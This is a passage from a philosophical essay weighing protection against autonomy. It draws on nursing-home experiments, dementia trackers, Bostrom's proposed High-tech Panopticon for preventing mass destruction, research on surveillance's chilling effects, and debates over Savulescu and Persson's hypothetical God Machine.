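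Later experiments point the same way but are also small. *Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence* describes one with 14 residents in each group. One group heard a message about personal control and received opportunities to exercise it, while the other heard about the home's commitment to caring for them. In groups this small, a change in one resident can noticeably shift the average.

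In another study, residents made decisions together. According to Parentgiving's *Patient Daily Living*, they used their lounge more than twice as much as their peers, were 40 per cent more satisfied with their lives and rated their own health 43 per cent better. Dr Knight, commenting on the results, said that residents also came to identify more with one another, so part of the benefit may have come from company. But unlike looking after a plant, deciding together how to run a shared room gives residents a little of the staff's authority, which matters for the loss-of-autonomy argument.

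### Visits that residents could control

In the same year as Langer and Rodin's first paper, the psychologist Richard Schulz published an experiment that came closer to isolating the effect of control. He arranged for students to visit residents of a retirement home. Some residents decided when the student came and how long the visit lasted. Others had no say but knew when to expect the student. A third group received visits without warning, and a fourth had no visits.

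Residents who controlled the visits did better than those who had surprise visits or no visits, but residents who only knew when the student was coming did about as well as those in control. Knowing what will happen lets a person look forward to it and plan the day around it, which may account for much of the apparent benefit of control. This supports the case for protection, because a protector with clear and stable rules could offer predictability while still making every decision itself.

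After the experiment ended and the visits stopped, Schulz and his colleague Barbara Hanusa checked on the residents again. Those who had controlled or predicted their visits had declined, while the others had stayed much the same. Missing the students can't fully explain the decline, because the residents who had surprise visits stopped seeing them too. Schulz and Hanusa suggested that the Connecticut residents kept their gains because they had learned to credit themselves, whereas the retirement-home residents had come to rely on something outsiders provided.

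The groups were small, so the decline may have been partly chance. If the decline was real, losing a choice that depends on someone else's goodwill may leave a person worse off than never having had it. Residents could choose when a visitor came but had no say in whether the visits continued. Under Pettit's theory of freedom, this would be domination, even though the researchers were kind and interfered with nobody.

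### Paying to keep control

A resident who insists on managing her own pills may think the nurses are careless, or she may admit that they make fewer mistakes than she does and still want to do it herself. Only the second motive supports the claim that people lose something when a competent protector takes over. Researchers can't distinguish the two motives with a satisfaction questionnaire, but economists have designed laboratory experiments that make this possible.

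In *The Control Premium* (2014), David Owens, Zachary Grossman and Ryan Fackler let participants bet on either themselves or a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. They separately asked participants how likely each of the two was to get it right. Someone who cared only about money would bet on whichever person they thought more likely to succeed. Participants bet on themselves more often than that, giving up some of the money they expected to win. Overconfidence doesn't explain this, because the comparison uses participants' own estimates, however inflated.

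Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz used a more elaborate method in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014). Each participant could keep a decision or hand it to a partner, and the experimenters found the point at which he was just willing to hand it over. At that point, keeping the decision gave him one gamble for money, and handing it over gave him another. The experimenters later measured how much each gamble was worth to him with no decision attached. If he cared only about money, the two should have been worth the same. Most participants valued the gamble that came with handing over the decision more highly, so they must have wanted extra money to part with the decision itself.

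These results support the idea that people care about deciding for themselves, apart from how well things turn out. But participants gave up some, not most, of their earnings for control, which suggests that many people would trade a decision for a large enough gain in safety. However, the experiments used small sums in a laboratory, and each measured how much people would give up to keep one decision at a time. A person who would give up any single decision for a little money might still refuse to give up all of them. These measurements also wouldn't settle the question for someone who thinks autonomy demands respect. On that view, staff shouldn't take over a competent resident's pills without her consent, even if she would have accepted ten dollars to let them.

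### Trackers instead of locked doors

Many people with dementia like to walk but can't find their way back. Care homes have often responded by locking the doors. An alternative is a location tag, worn on the wrist or in a shoe, that shows staff where a resident is and alerts them if she leaves an agreed area. She can still walk round the garden or down to the shop, and someone fetches her if she gets lost.

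Sensors can do something similar at night. If a mat beside the bed alerts staff when a resident gets up, they don't need to open her door every two hours to check on her. In both cases she gains freedom or privacy because staff know more about what she is doing.

A location tag gives a resident more options if it replaces a locked door, but if she already comes and goes as she pleases, it adds no options and lets staff see where she spends her afternoons. A bedroom camera might show that she has fallen, but it also films her getting undressed. A floor sensor could detect many falls without filming her.

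Alistair Niemeijer and colleagues observed people with dementia or intellectual disabilities in two Dutch care facilities and saw mixed reactions to such devices. Some residents explored places that had been closed to them, and some got lost there or withdrew. Others resisted the devices because they felt stigmatised, disliked being watched or missed having company. This kind of observation can't show how common each reaction is, but the complaint about company is important because a manager who buys trackers may decide that nobody needs to go along on the walk.

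Consent is also difficult because a person with advanced dementia may not understand what the tag is for. Relatives or staff therefore usually decide for her. If she pulls the tag off every morning, that is some evidence that she doesn't want to wear it.

A tracker can increase both a resident's freedom of movement and the staff's power over her. She may get much further from the building, but the staff can find her wherever she goes, and they can shrink the permitted area after a single incident. Without a written agreement, her walks depend on who is on duty. An agreement would help if it said who may see her location, when staff may bring her back, and how she or her family can object.

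### From frail residents to a whole society

A resident whose main decisions concern a houseplant is uncomfortably close to Raz's man in the pit, who can decide when to eat and sleep. A plant might make him more cheerful, but he would still lack autonomy. Small choices may improve the alertness, activity and well-being that Langer and Rodin measured, but autonomy also needs choices about things that matter, such as whether to stay in the home, whom to share a room with and whether to have a risky operation. Small choices are worth offering, especially since they are so easy to provide, but they don't make up for the absence of large ones. They can even make that absence harder to notice, as when relatives touring a home overlook the locked door because they see residents being offered a choice of soup.

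The experiments also gave more choices to people who had very few, whereas a society-wide protector would take some away from people who have many. A little extra choice may help someone who has almost none a lot, while a healthy adult who could no longer commit an assault might not notice any change.

The residents had also spent a lifetime making decisions before they moved in, so the Connecticut experiment may have revived skills they already had. Children who grew up under a very protective system might never acquire those skills, and a study of eighty-year-olds can't show whether a few small choices would be enough for children to learn them.

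Care homes also operate within a society that limits what they can do. A daughter can visit unannounced and move her mother elsewhere. Inspectors can close a bad home, and courts can hear complaints against it. These outside checks are much of what makes the staff's power tolerable. If a protector had authority over all of society, people would have nowhere else to move, and there might be no inspector strong enough to overrule it.

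## Bostrom's surveillance system for preventing mass destruction

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a system that would watch everyone on Earth. He considers it because technology may one day let a single person kill millions, and a society that could only punish such people afterwards might not survive.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do some harm or have mixed effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back because they can't un-invent a technology. He thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck rather than careful policy.

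Bostrom uses nuclear weapons to show what he means by luck. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. He imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard had instead discovered, in the 1930s, how to set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. A government could ban nuclear physics, but some of the dismissed physicists would work out why. It could also confiscate glass and batteries, but it would never find them all. Before long, hundreds of people might each destroy a city, out of hatred, delusion or curiosity, or for ransom.

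Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world is governed very differently. At present, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone rejects, and no institution can reliably settle the worst conflicts between states. People's motives vary widely, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. By "devastation" Bostrom means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or the loss of more than half the world's economic output for over a decade.

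The case for watching everyone depends on black balls that a person or small group could use alone as weapons, such as the glass-and-battery bomb or an engineered virus. Other black balls might tempt states to strike first, and surveillance of citizens would do little about that. Still others might lead millions of people to do slight damage that adds up, like a much worse version of global warming, but governments could usually punish polluters afterwards.

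### Why punishment would not be enough

Bostrom uses "apocalyptic residual" for the people who would cause mass destruction whatever the consequences for themselves. He finds it plausible that this group includes more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide. Even if the police caught every offender, the threat of prison wouldn't deter someone willing to die with his victims. Ordinary murder rates show that deterrence is imperfect. A society can survive those failures, but it might not survive ones that destroy a few hundred cities.

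Persuasion or better psychiatric care might shrink the group, but Bostrom argues that this would help surprisingly little. Nobody knows how destructive a new weapon would be. If it let an ordinary person kill at least a million people, he considers death tolls of one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion and everyone about equally likely. The deadlier the weapon, the fewer attackers it takes to devastate civilisation, so halving the group prevents disaster only if the number of attackers required lies between the group's old size and its new one. The range from one million deaths to everyone spans about four tenfold steps, and halving covers about three-tenths of one step. Halving the group would therefore cut the risk by 7 or 8 per cent, which is within Bostrom's own estimate of 5 to 10 per cent.

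Secrecy fails too, because other scientists will eventually make the same discovery. Controlling ingredients works for rare materials like plutonium, but not for common ones like glass. If a weapon is easy to make from common materials and there is no good defence against it, the remaining option is to stop each attempt while the attacker is still preparing.

### How the High-tech Panopticon works

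The original panopticon was Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch any inmate. Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon" would work in five steps.

1. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" round the neck, with cameras and microphones facing in all directions. People may take it off only where other sensors cover the area, as they would in most buildings and vehicles.
2. The tag continuously sends encrypted video and sound to remote computers. AI software classifies what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other clues.
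3. If the software detects suspicious activity, it sends the recording to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" watches and listens.
4. The officer can speak to the wearer through the tag and ask for an explanation or a better view. The officer can also send an inspector, a police unit or a drone.
5. If the wearer ignores repeated warnings, the police may make an arrest.

The software blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces and name tags until investigators need them. Other software and people monitor the officers for abuse. Bostrom also suggests a version in which 100 randomly chosen citizens see an anonymous clip, and the authorities receive it only if at least ten of them think it deserves investigation. He chose the Orwellian name "freedom tag" to remind readers what else such a device could do.

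People flagged by this system can explain themselves to another person, which a driver whose car won't start cannot do. A chemistry teacher, for example, could explain that she is preparing a loud demonstration. This matters because false alarms would be an even bigger problem than with alcohol sensors. If the software wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand, and one person in a million is a real attacker, it will flag about a thousand innocent people for each attacker. A short conversation with each of them might be tolerable, but a prison sentence would not be.

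But talking to suspects works only if an attack takes time to prepare. Bostrom accepts that success would also depend on how visible the preparations are and whether they look different from lawful activity. Assembling a bomb in a kitchen looks unusual, but a biologist growing a virus for an attack may look just like a colleague growing one for a vaccine.

Cost may be less of an obstacle than it seems. Bostrom calculates that if the price fell to around 140 dollars per person a year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP. For eight billion people, the total would be about 1.1 trillion dollars a year. He doesn't claim the system would already be this cheap, but cameras, data storage and computing have been getting cheaper. He also thinks that at that price the system would probably pay for itself by reducing spending on police, courts and prisons.

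### What Bostrom does not claim

Bostrom told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". It claims that a general ability to survive black balls would require very effective preventive policing, supported by mass surveillance, as well as better ways of solving the worst problems between states. He also acknowledged "huge downsides" and "massive risks". Cherwell's *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*, published after he gave a TED talk on the subject in Vancouver, nevertheless reported that he had argued in favour of mass surveillance.

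Bostrom doesn't say whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it's false. He treats the hypothesis as one reason for more surveillance, which gets stronger roughly in proportion to how probable the hypothesis is. He doesn't say whether the reasons against more surveillance are stronger.

Bostrom's argument also supports only a narrow power to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly rejects. His main example is acts that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose. The argument does not support using the tags against drug use or political protest in a country where people disagree about them. But this limit would not protect a tiny sect whose harmless rituals disgust everyone else. Bostrom adds that the majority should include "power-weighted" stakeholders, which gives influential people a larger say. The hypothesis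 itself does not require the new power to be legitimate, so it is compatible with one dominant country imposing the system on the rest.

If the system kept to these limits, it would forbid very little. Hardly anyone plans to destroy a city, and Raz would not consider being unable to do so a loss of autonomy. People could still marry badly, change jobs or ruin a business, and their choices would still determine what happened. Judged only by the acts it blocks, the High-tech Panopticon would restrict most people's daily lives less than an alcohol interlock does. The greater harms come from constant observation and the power it gives to the people in charge.

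### What being watched discourages

Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people avoid lawful behaviour because they fear how the authorities may respond. These effects are hard to prove because nobody can observe what people would have said or read if they hadn't felt watched. The US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to surveillance in 2013 partly because it found such fears "too speculative".

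In June 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden revealed that the US National Security Agency was monitoring internet use on a huge scale. The monitoring had begun earlier, so the disclosures mainly changed what people knew. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, used the disclosures to test whether people stop reading about sensitive subjects when they learn that the government may be watching.

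One study used a list of terrorism-related terms from the US Department of Homeland Security to find 48 matching articles on the English Wikipedia, including "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". According to The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), 415 people rated how sensitive the topics were, for instance by saying whether they would delete their browser history after reading about them. The articles had 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014.

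Penney fitted one trend line to traffic in the months before the June 2013 disclosures and another to the months after, then measured the gap between the lines at the time of the disclosures. He used this method, called an interrupted time series, because traffic might already have been falling, so comparing average views before and after could mislead. The Signpost gives the immediate fall as more than 30 per cent, while Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016), a summary from the institute where Penney was a fellow, gives it as nearly 30 per cent. The trend also changed after June, which he interprets as a sign of a lasting effect.

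Views of a group of supposedly safer articles, about US security forces, fell much less than views of the terrorism articles, according to The Express Tribune's *Traffic to Wikipedia terrorism entries plunged after Snowden revelations, study finds*. The data cover only desktop computers, and readers were moving to phones at the time, but that move could explain only a slow decline, not a sudden one that was much larger for terrorism. The effect of news events is harder to rule out. Bombers attacked the Boston Marathon in April 2013, and if this sent unusual numbers of people to articles about terrorism, part of the fall may have been traffic returning to normal. An earlier study of Google searches found a drop of only 5 per cent for sensitive terms. There is good evidence for some chilling effect, but its size is uncertain.

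Reading about dirty bombs stayed legal throughout, but some readers apparently stopped doing it. Freedom tags might have a larger effect, because their cameras would see every page a person read and nobody could forget about a device hanging round their neck. But people might instead get used to the tags. Penney cites researchers who expect chilling effects to fade as attitudes to privacy change, although he found no quick recovery in his own data for the 14 months after the disclosures.

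Evidence from East Germany covers a much longer period. Its secret police, the Stasi, recruited ordinary citizens to inform on people around them. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021) asked whether places with more informers were still different after German reunification. The Stasi may have recruited more informers where people were already distrustful, so a simple comparison could confuse cause and effect. The economists therefore compared areas on either side of administrative borders. They also used a statistical technique called an instrumental variable to isolate differences in spying that came from the Stasi's own organisation rather than local conditions.

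People in areas that had more spies continued to trust each other and institutions less. The same economists' 2016 working paper, which used county figures for informers in the 1980s, also found less social activity, lower self-employment and higher unemployment in counties with more informers. More people moved away from these counties during the 1990s and 2000s.

These results don't fully apply to freedom tags. The Stasi served a dictatorship that punished dissent, and its informers were often colleagues or friends. Being reported by a friend gives someone a reason to distrust friends, which being recorded by a camera doesn't. Bostrom suggests that good surveillance could increase trust, since people would have less to fear from strangers. But they would be trusting the system rather than the strangers. A woman who lends her car to a stranger because he could never get away with stealing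 it gets no practice in judging whether he is honest. Over time, that could weaken her ability to choose whom to trust.

### Capture by a despot

A ruler who gained control of the tags could use them to find every opponent. Dissidents under an ordinary dictatorship can meet in a kitchen or send encrypted messages, but under the High-tech Panopticon, sensors would monitor the kitchen and cameras could read the messages on the screen. Bostrom raises this danger and adds that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, political progress might end for good, because nobody could try an alternative and show that it worked better.

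Building the system in advance but hardly using it until an emergency would reduce the danger, though Bostrom admits that some of the risk would remain. He quotes Julian Sanchez, a critic of government surveillance, who imagined compulsory cameras in every home that officials could switch on only with a warrant. Even if officials obeyed the law for years, a less scrupulous government could later abuse the cameras. If only officials' restraint kept the cameras off, residents would also suffer domination from the start.

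Bostrom's main reply is "structured transparency". Several independent bodies would have to give permission before the system could operate, and each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision. This would make abuse harder, and would reduce domination if the bodies were truly independent and ordinary people could challenge their decisions. But the members of those bodies would wear tags too, so a faction that got hold of the recordings could watch the people responsible for stopping it.

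Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, is more hopeful about how surveillance could be designed. He asks whether people could develop "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees that it would protect liberty as well as stop catastrophes. He notes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi knew about a typical citizen, yet large technology companies seem to have done surprisingly little harm to individuals with what they know. Most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight, so he expects designers could improve them greatly. The comparison with Apple is only partly reassuring because, as Nielsen says, the company has no power of life and death over him, and he can buy another phone.

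Bostrom argues that if one malicious person could start a pandemic that killed billions, it would be unacceptable for any country to opt out of the High-tech Panopticon, even one whose constitution protected privacy. A citizen who objected therefore couldn't emigrate to a country without surveillance tags.

Bostrom also argues that refusing to build the system might not prevent tyranny. After the first city was destroyed, frightened governments might hastily build a much worse system, so building one carefully beforehand could lower the risk. This is a good reason to design safeguards early, but a weaker reason to build the whole system early, because the next government could also use the finished equipment.

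A tyranny might even create more people who want to destroy the world. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković names this effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, and she later invites aliens to invade Earth. The idea is plausible, but a novel is weak evidence about real terrorists. Even if a tyranny doubled the apocalyptic residual, the risk would rise only about as much as it would fall if the residual were halved.

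### Creeping scope

A system built to stop mass murder could easily be used for other purposes. Once the cameras exist, using them against burglary would take little extra effort, and a politician who refused would have to justify that decision to burglary victims. The system might then be used against tax evasion and illegal protest. Rich's worry about new uses for the sensors in cars applies much more strongly to a device that records everything.

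Bostrom's argument that the system is affordable already relies on some of this expansion, because the savings he expects come from regular law enforcement rather than from preventing catastrophes. Nearly everyone condemns murder and robbery, so stopping them might fit within his limit. But each crime added to the list gives more officials a reason to look at the recordings, and many of the laws that fill courts and prisons have much less than 99 per cent support.

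A government could write the permitted uses into law and require separate approval for any addition. The designers could also restrict the software to recognising a few kinds of weapon. These limits would help as long as courts and voters could enforce them. Bostrom mentions a smaller system that would require tags only for people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern". That would spare most people, but it would miss attackers nobody suspected, and officials would decide who went on the list.

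The EU's AI Act of 2024 already restricts one way of making such a list. It bans AI systems that assess or predict the risk of a person committing a crime solely by profiling them or assessing their personality traits. AI may still support a human assessment of whether someone is involved in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. The Act also exempts systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

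A tag that reacted to someone building a bomb would probably not break the ban, because it would be responding to evidence of a crime in progress. The ban is more relevant to another extreme measure Bostrom mentions, imprisoning people whenever unreliable indicators suggest a greater than 1 per cent chance that they will try to destroy a city. The Act would prohibit that prediction if the indicators were only profiles and personality scores. But a government would probably claim the national security exemption for either scheme, so the exemption could matter more than the ban.

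### Lost experiments in living

Mill valued "experiments of living", in which people try unusual ways of life and others learn from the results. Many of these experiments begin in private, among a few people who aren't yet ready to defend them. A young man who doubts his family's religion may want to attend another church for a year before he tells anyone. Bostrom recognises that constant recording could make people "guarded and blandly conventional", and that people with unpopular beliefs could no longer stay anonymous.

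Bostrom's privacy protections would partly solve this problem. If software discarded everything except signs of a weapon, the young man's family would never find out about the church. But he would have to trust that it did, because he couldn't check. The fall in Wikipedia traffic followed news of what an agency could see, and readers didn't need to know anyone it had harmed. A promise of good behaviour may therefore do little for the people who most need privacy, such as minorities that earlier governments have persecuted.

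Surveillance would also make some experiments easier. Women who avoid walking alone at night might go out more if attackers knew they would always be caught. Bostrom expects new kinds of social and economic life where people no longer fear crime. Violent places would gain the most from this, but everyone would face the pressure to conform.

### Whether the world is vulnerable

All these drawbacks might be worth accepting if a black ball were coming, but nobody knows whether one is. Nielsen proposes a rival "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which technology is extremely unlikely to make the end of civilisation near-inevitable, even without much stronger policing. He takes Bostrom's Vulnerable World Hypothesis seriously, but points out that no ordinary experiment could decide between the two. Both concern all the technologies people might ever invent, and how dangerous each technology would be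 depends on what else exists at the time, just as fire is much less dangerous in a city with fire engines and building codes.

Past surprises are a reason not to dismiss the danger. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, a senior American officer who had taught physics and chemistry, was sure the atomic bomb would never go off. But uncertainty about which weapons are possible could also justify almost any precaution, since a government that wanted more power could always point to a weapon nobody had invented yet.

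Bostrom argues against waiting for a particular threat to appear before building the system. He says it would take years to build, while a dangerous discovery might give only days or hours of warning. For example, a laboratory could publish a result one week, and a blogger could explain the next week how anyone might use it to kill. The system would then be ready too late. This argument is much weaker for weapons that need rare equipment, because governments would have time to control the equipment first.

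Some threats may also be foreseeable. Ćirković objects that comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn makes it look more random than it is. He wants researchers to map how possible technologies depend on one another, so that governments can identify dangerous lines of work before anyone completes them. Although the map would miss some surprises and might help attackers find dangerous technologies, making it wouldn't require people to wear cameras.

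Bostrom recommends starting with narrower measures. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that fewer people would own the machines that make it. Laboratories that handle dangerous viruses could check the backgrounds of their staff, and governments could pay for better air filters and earlier detection of outbreaks. These steps would restrict a few thousand specialists instead of recording eight billion people. Bostrom warns that they would protect against only some black balls, perhaps temporarily. They would not stop someone from making a weapon out of glass and a battery, but nobody has shown that such a weapon is possible.

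## A machine that stops people from deciding to commit grave crimes

The philosophers Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson imagined a "God Machine" that monitors every mind. When someone is about to decide to commit murder, torture or rape, the machine changes the decision without the person noticing. It does not prevent lesser wrongs. Bostrom's freedom tags, by contrast, would record what people do, and police would still have to reach an attacker in time.

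### How the God Machine works

Savulescu and Persson (2012) told the machine's story in *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine*, which Vagena (2018) translated into Greek as *Ηθική Ενίσχυση, Ελευθερία και το Μηχάνημα του Θεού*. In the story, set in 2050, scientists have learned to alter the genes of human embryos so that each neuron responds to invisible light from outside and sends out a signal when it fires. A worldwide network sends these signals to an immensely powerful computer that teaches and improves itself. The computer follows everyone's thoughts, beliefs, desires and intentions, and can change them within nanoseconds.

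The machine acts only when someone is about to harm a sentient being's interests beyond a certain threshold. If a man intends to kill and would certainly go through with it, the machine makes him "change his mind". Small lies and infidelity fall below the threshold. By 2050 the machine seldom has to act, because medical treatments and other methods have made people so altruistic and fair that they almost never choose to do wrong.

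Savulescu and Persson call such treatments moral enhancement and distinguish them from the machine. In the same paper, a mathematician called John walks past a beggar every day and looks away. After he starts taking a drug that helps him imagine other people's suffering, he gives her an apple. The drug changes what John notices and cares about, but he still acts for his own reasons, whereas the God Machine replaces a person's decision without giving them any reason to change it. In *Enharrisment* (2016), Persson and Savulescu accept that the machine undermines freedom and isn't a moral enhancement.

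They don't expect anyone to build the machine soon, if ever. They use it to test whether most people's dislike of the idea has any good reason behind it. The machine is useful for this because it lacks many of the faults of real prevention. Nobody goes to prison or gets stranded by a car that won't start. Because it reads intentions, it can also distinguish a murderer from someone who causes a death by accident, which Rich thought no ordinary preventive device could do reliably.

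A machine that looks for wicked decisions will miss disasters that nobody intended. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), John Harris, a philosopher at the University of Manchester, makes this point against Persson and Savulescu's broader programme. He cites the astronomer Martin Rees's warning that a global village will have global village idiots. Persson and Savulescu later suggested that the machine might also block unintentional killings. It would then have to interfere with people who had not decided to do anything wrong, such as a tired technician about to leave a laboratory freezer open.

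### Harris and the freedom to fall

Harris made his main objection before the machine was proposed. In 2008, Persson and Savulescu argued that safe moral enhancement should be compulsory if it ever became available, because one malicious person might soon be able to kill millions. Harris answered with a line from John Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God describes the first man as "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall."

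Harris argues that people can know what is good and still fail to do it, so doing it takes a choice. If they cannot choose the bad, they do not really choose the good either, and "there is no virtue in doing what you must." He concludes that a society should give people moral, legal and practical reasons to avoid wrongdoing, but should not make wrongdoing impossible. He says he would not wish to give up freedom to survive, though he admits he might lack the courage when the time came.

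"Free to fall" could mean free to do wrong or free to choose to do wrong. An alcohol interlock removes only the first freedom, because a drunk person can still decide to drive and turn the key. The God Machine is meant to remove both. Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, finds ambiguities in Harris's objection and proposes an Aristotelian reading. For Aristotle, acting virtuously means choosing the act for its own sake, from a settled character. Pugh thinks this reading may help Harris against the God Machine, but Harris would still have to explain why the freedom to fall is worth more than the good behaviour people would gain by giving it up.

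Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, reply that the loss is small. Harris had claimed that the machine would stop anyone from learning from moral mistakes, but they point out that people could still steal, lie and cheat on their taxes, and regret it afterwards. They're right, because hardly anyone learns not to murder by committing a murder, and whatever a murderer does learn is worth much less than the victim's life.

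Persson and Savulescu also borrow a speech from Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*. Ivan describes a couple who abuse their small daughter, and he asks why anyone should know good and evil "when it costs so much". He is attacking what philosophers of religion call the free-will defence, which holds that God allows evil because the freedom to do evil is worth having. Douglas (2013) points out in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation* that a similar thought underlies the objection to moral enhancement. Anyone who uses that thought against the God Machine should therefore be ready to say that preserving the parents' freedom justified letting the girl suffer.

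Persson and Savulescu then ask why people who are comfortable with an all-knowing God object to an all-knowing machine. They say that nobody complains that God violates their privacy, and that the machine, unlike God, would stop the torture of children. This comparison has little force against Harris, who thinks all gods are fictional or mythical. Believers can also answer that God, unlike a machine, cannot make mistakes or fall into the wrong hands. Persson and Savulescu reply that a God who permits such cruelty might not be trustworthy either, but doubting God doesn't give anyone a reason to trust a computer.

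Others disagree about how much the freedom to fall matters. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the debate, quotes the philosopher David DeGrazia, who thinks moral behaviour is extremely important regardless of how free it is, and Bronstein, who doubts that moral perfection is worth a large-scale loss of autonomy. DeGrazia would clearly have the better case if only would-be murderers lost anything, but the machine reads everyone's mind to find them. A fair comparison would weigh the lives it saves against the loss of privacy for billions of people who would never have killed anybody. Persson and Savulescu avoid this objection by suggesting that people may have no right to privacy, but few of their critics would agree.

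### Removing permission and removing ability

Savulescu and Persson also claim that people already lack the freedom the machine would take away, because the law forbids serious crime. "We are not free to commit serious crime even now," they write in a passage the review quotes.

This blurs Rich's distinction between "shouldn't" and "can't". The God Machine takes away people's ability to commit murder, whereas a law only forbids it. Persson and Savulescu accept this difference in their 2016 reply and concede that the machine might therefore interfere more in people's lives than the law does, but they think the horror of the acts justifies the interference.

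Someone who is only forbidden to do something still has to apply the rule herself. For example, a ship's captain whose hull has been torn open may have to decide whether to seal a flooding compartment. Sealing it will drown three sailors inside but save the ship and two hundred others. No one involved is wicked, and the three have not agreed to die. Under ordinary law, she decides, and a court reviews her decision afterwards. Under the God Machine, somebody must have settled in advance whether sealing the door counts as killing the innocent. If it does, the machine will make her decide to leave the door open, and she will think the decision was her own.

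Hard cases like the captain's are rare, and most murderers have no such excuse. But these cases are a drawback of removing people's ability to choose murder, and that drawback is no smaller because murder is already illegal.

The machine also changes what it means to obey a moral rule. A man who hates his neighbour but leaves him alone because killing is wrong has made a moral choice, even if nobody thanks him for it. Harris worries that once the man cannot kill, his restraint no longer counts as his own. Savulescu and Persson think it still does, drawing on a famous argument about responsibility.

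### Frankfurt's idle mechanism

Many philosophers once assumed that people are responsible for an act only if they could have done otherwise, a claim known as the principle of alternate possibilities. Harry Frankfurt argued against it in 1969 with a new type of thought experiment, which Persson and Savulescu adapted.

Suppose a nurse is alone at night with a rich patient who has left money to her in his will. She considers giving him an overdose but decides not to, because it would be murder. She doesn't know that her brain contains what Persson and Savulescu call a "freaky mechanism". If she had been about to decide on the overdose, the mechanism would have made her decide against it, but she never was, so it did nothing.

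The nurse could not have decided to kill him, yet she seems to deserve as much credit as any other nurse. If a surgeon had removed the mechanism the day before, she would have had the same thoughts and made the same decision for the same reasons. Frankfurt concludes that responsibility depends on what actually led to a decision, not on what would have happened if the person had started to decide differently. If this is right, the God Machine does not reduce the credit due to the great majority of people, because it never interferes with their decisions.

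Critics of Frankfurt, such as David Widerker, ask what triggers the mechanism. It might respond to some earlier sign, such as a pattern in the nurse's brain. If that sign always leads to a decision to kill, her decision was settled before she made it, and people who think responsibility requires an open future won't agree that she was responsible. If the sign is unreliable, she could have decided to kill before the mechanism stopped her, so she had an alternative.

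Persson and Savulescu's description of the God Machine allows this second possibility. They say it acts when someone is about to decide on a terrible act "or immediately after such a decision has been made". If it acts afterwards, people can still decide to murder, although the decision lasts only a moment and has no effect. That version gives Harris a little of the freedom he wants, but it is a poor example of responsibility without alternatives. The version that acts before the decision is a better example, but only for those who already accept that people can be responsible for a decision that was settled in advance.

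Harris also argued that if people can be responsible without alternatives, it can't be true that "ought" implies "can", the widely accepted principle that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Persson and Savulescu answer that their view doesn't imply that anyone has an impossible duty. The nurse ought to spare her patient and can, although she can't do the opposite. This reply succeeds because the principle requires that people be able to do their duty, not that they also be able to neglect it.

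### The locked room

Harris compares the nurse's position to being in a locked room without knowing it is locked. The example goes back to John Locke, who describes a man carried into a room while asleep. The man wakes to find someone there he has longed to see. He is glad to stay and never tries the door, which is locked.

Harris says a man who is locked in but believes he could go isn't free to leave. Persson and Savulescu agree, but they insist that he stays freely, because he thinks about leaving and decides to stay, exactly as he would if the door were open. They also imagine a man who has no idea whether the door is locked. He could check, but he doesn't bother because he wants to stay anyway. They argue that it would be strange if whether he stays freely depended on whether the door is locked, which he has freely chosen not to find out.

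Locke thought instead that the man stays voluntarily but "is not at liberty not to stay". This distinction settles most of the dispute. Whether he stays voluntarily depends on his reasons, which the lock doesn't affect, while his liberty depends on what would happen if he tried to leave. He can work out why he stayed by thinking about it, but he has to try the handle to learn whether he is free to leave.

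The locked room example also depends on the man not knowing about the lock, whereas people in the story of 2050 know about the God Machine. Young (2020) argues in *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment* that this makes them different from people today, who deserve praise for not committing terrible acts partly because they know they could. If the man knew the door was locked, he could be happy to stay, but there would be little point in deliberating about it.

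Someone who never thinks about murder would hardly notice this difference. It matters more to a man who is tempted to kill his neighbour. Today he has to talk himself out of it, lock his gun away or ring a friend. With the machine, he knows he cannot kill anyone, so he needn't do any of these things. His neighbour is safe from murder, but the man may become worse at controlling himself. He would still have to resist smaller temptations, such as hitting his neighbour or poisoning the neighbour's hedge, so he would still get some practice at self-control.

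### A cancelled passport and swapped pills

Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, replied with examples of people who lose something without finding out. In one, a government secretly cancels a woman's passport. She has no travel plans, but she is proud of the passport and likes knowing that she could go. Border officials would turn her back if she tried to leave, but she never tries. Harris thinks it would be odd to say that she had suffered no harm.

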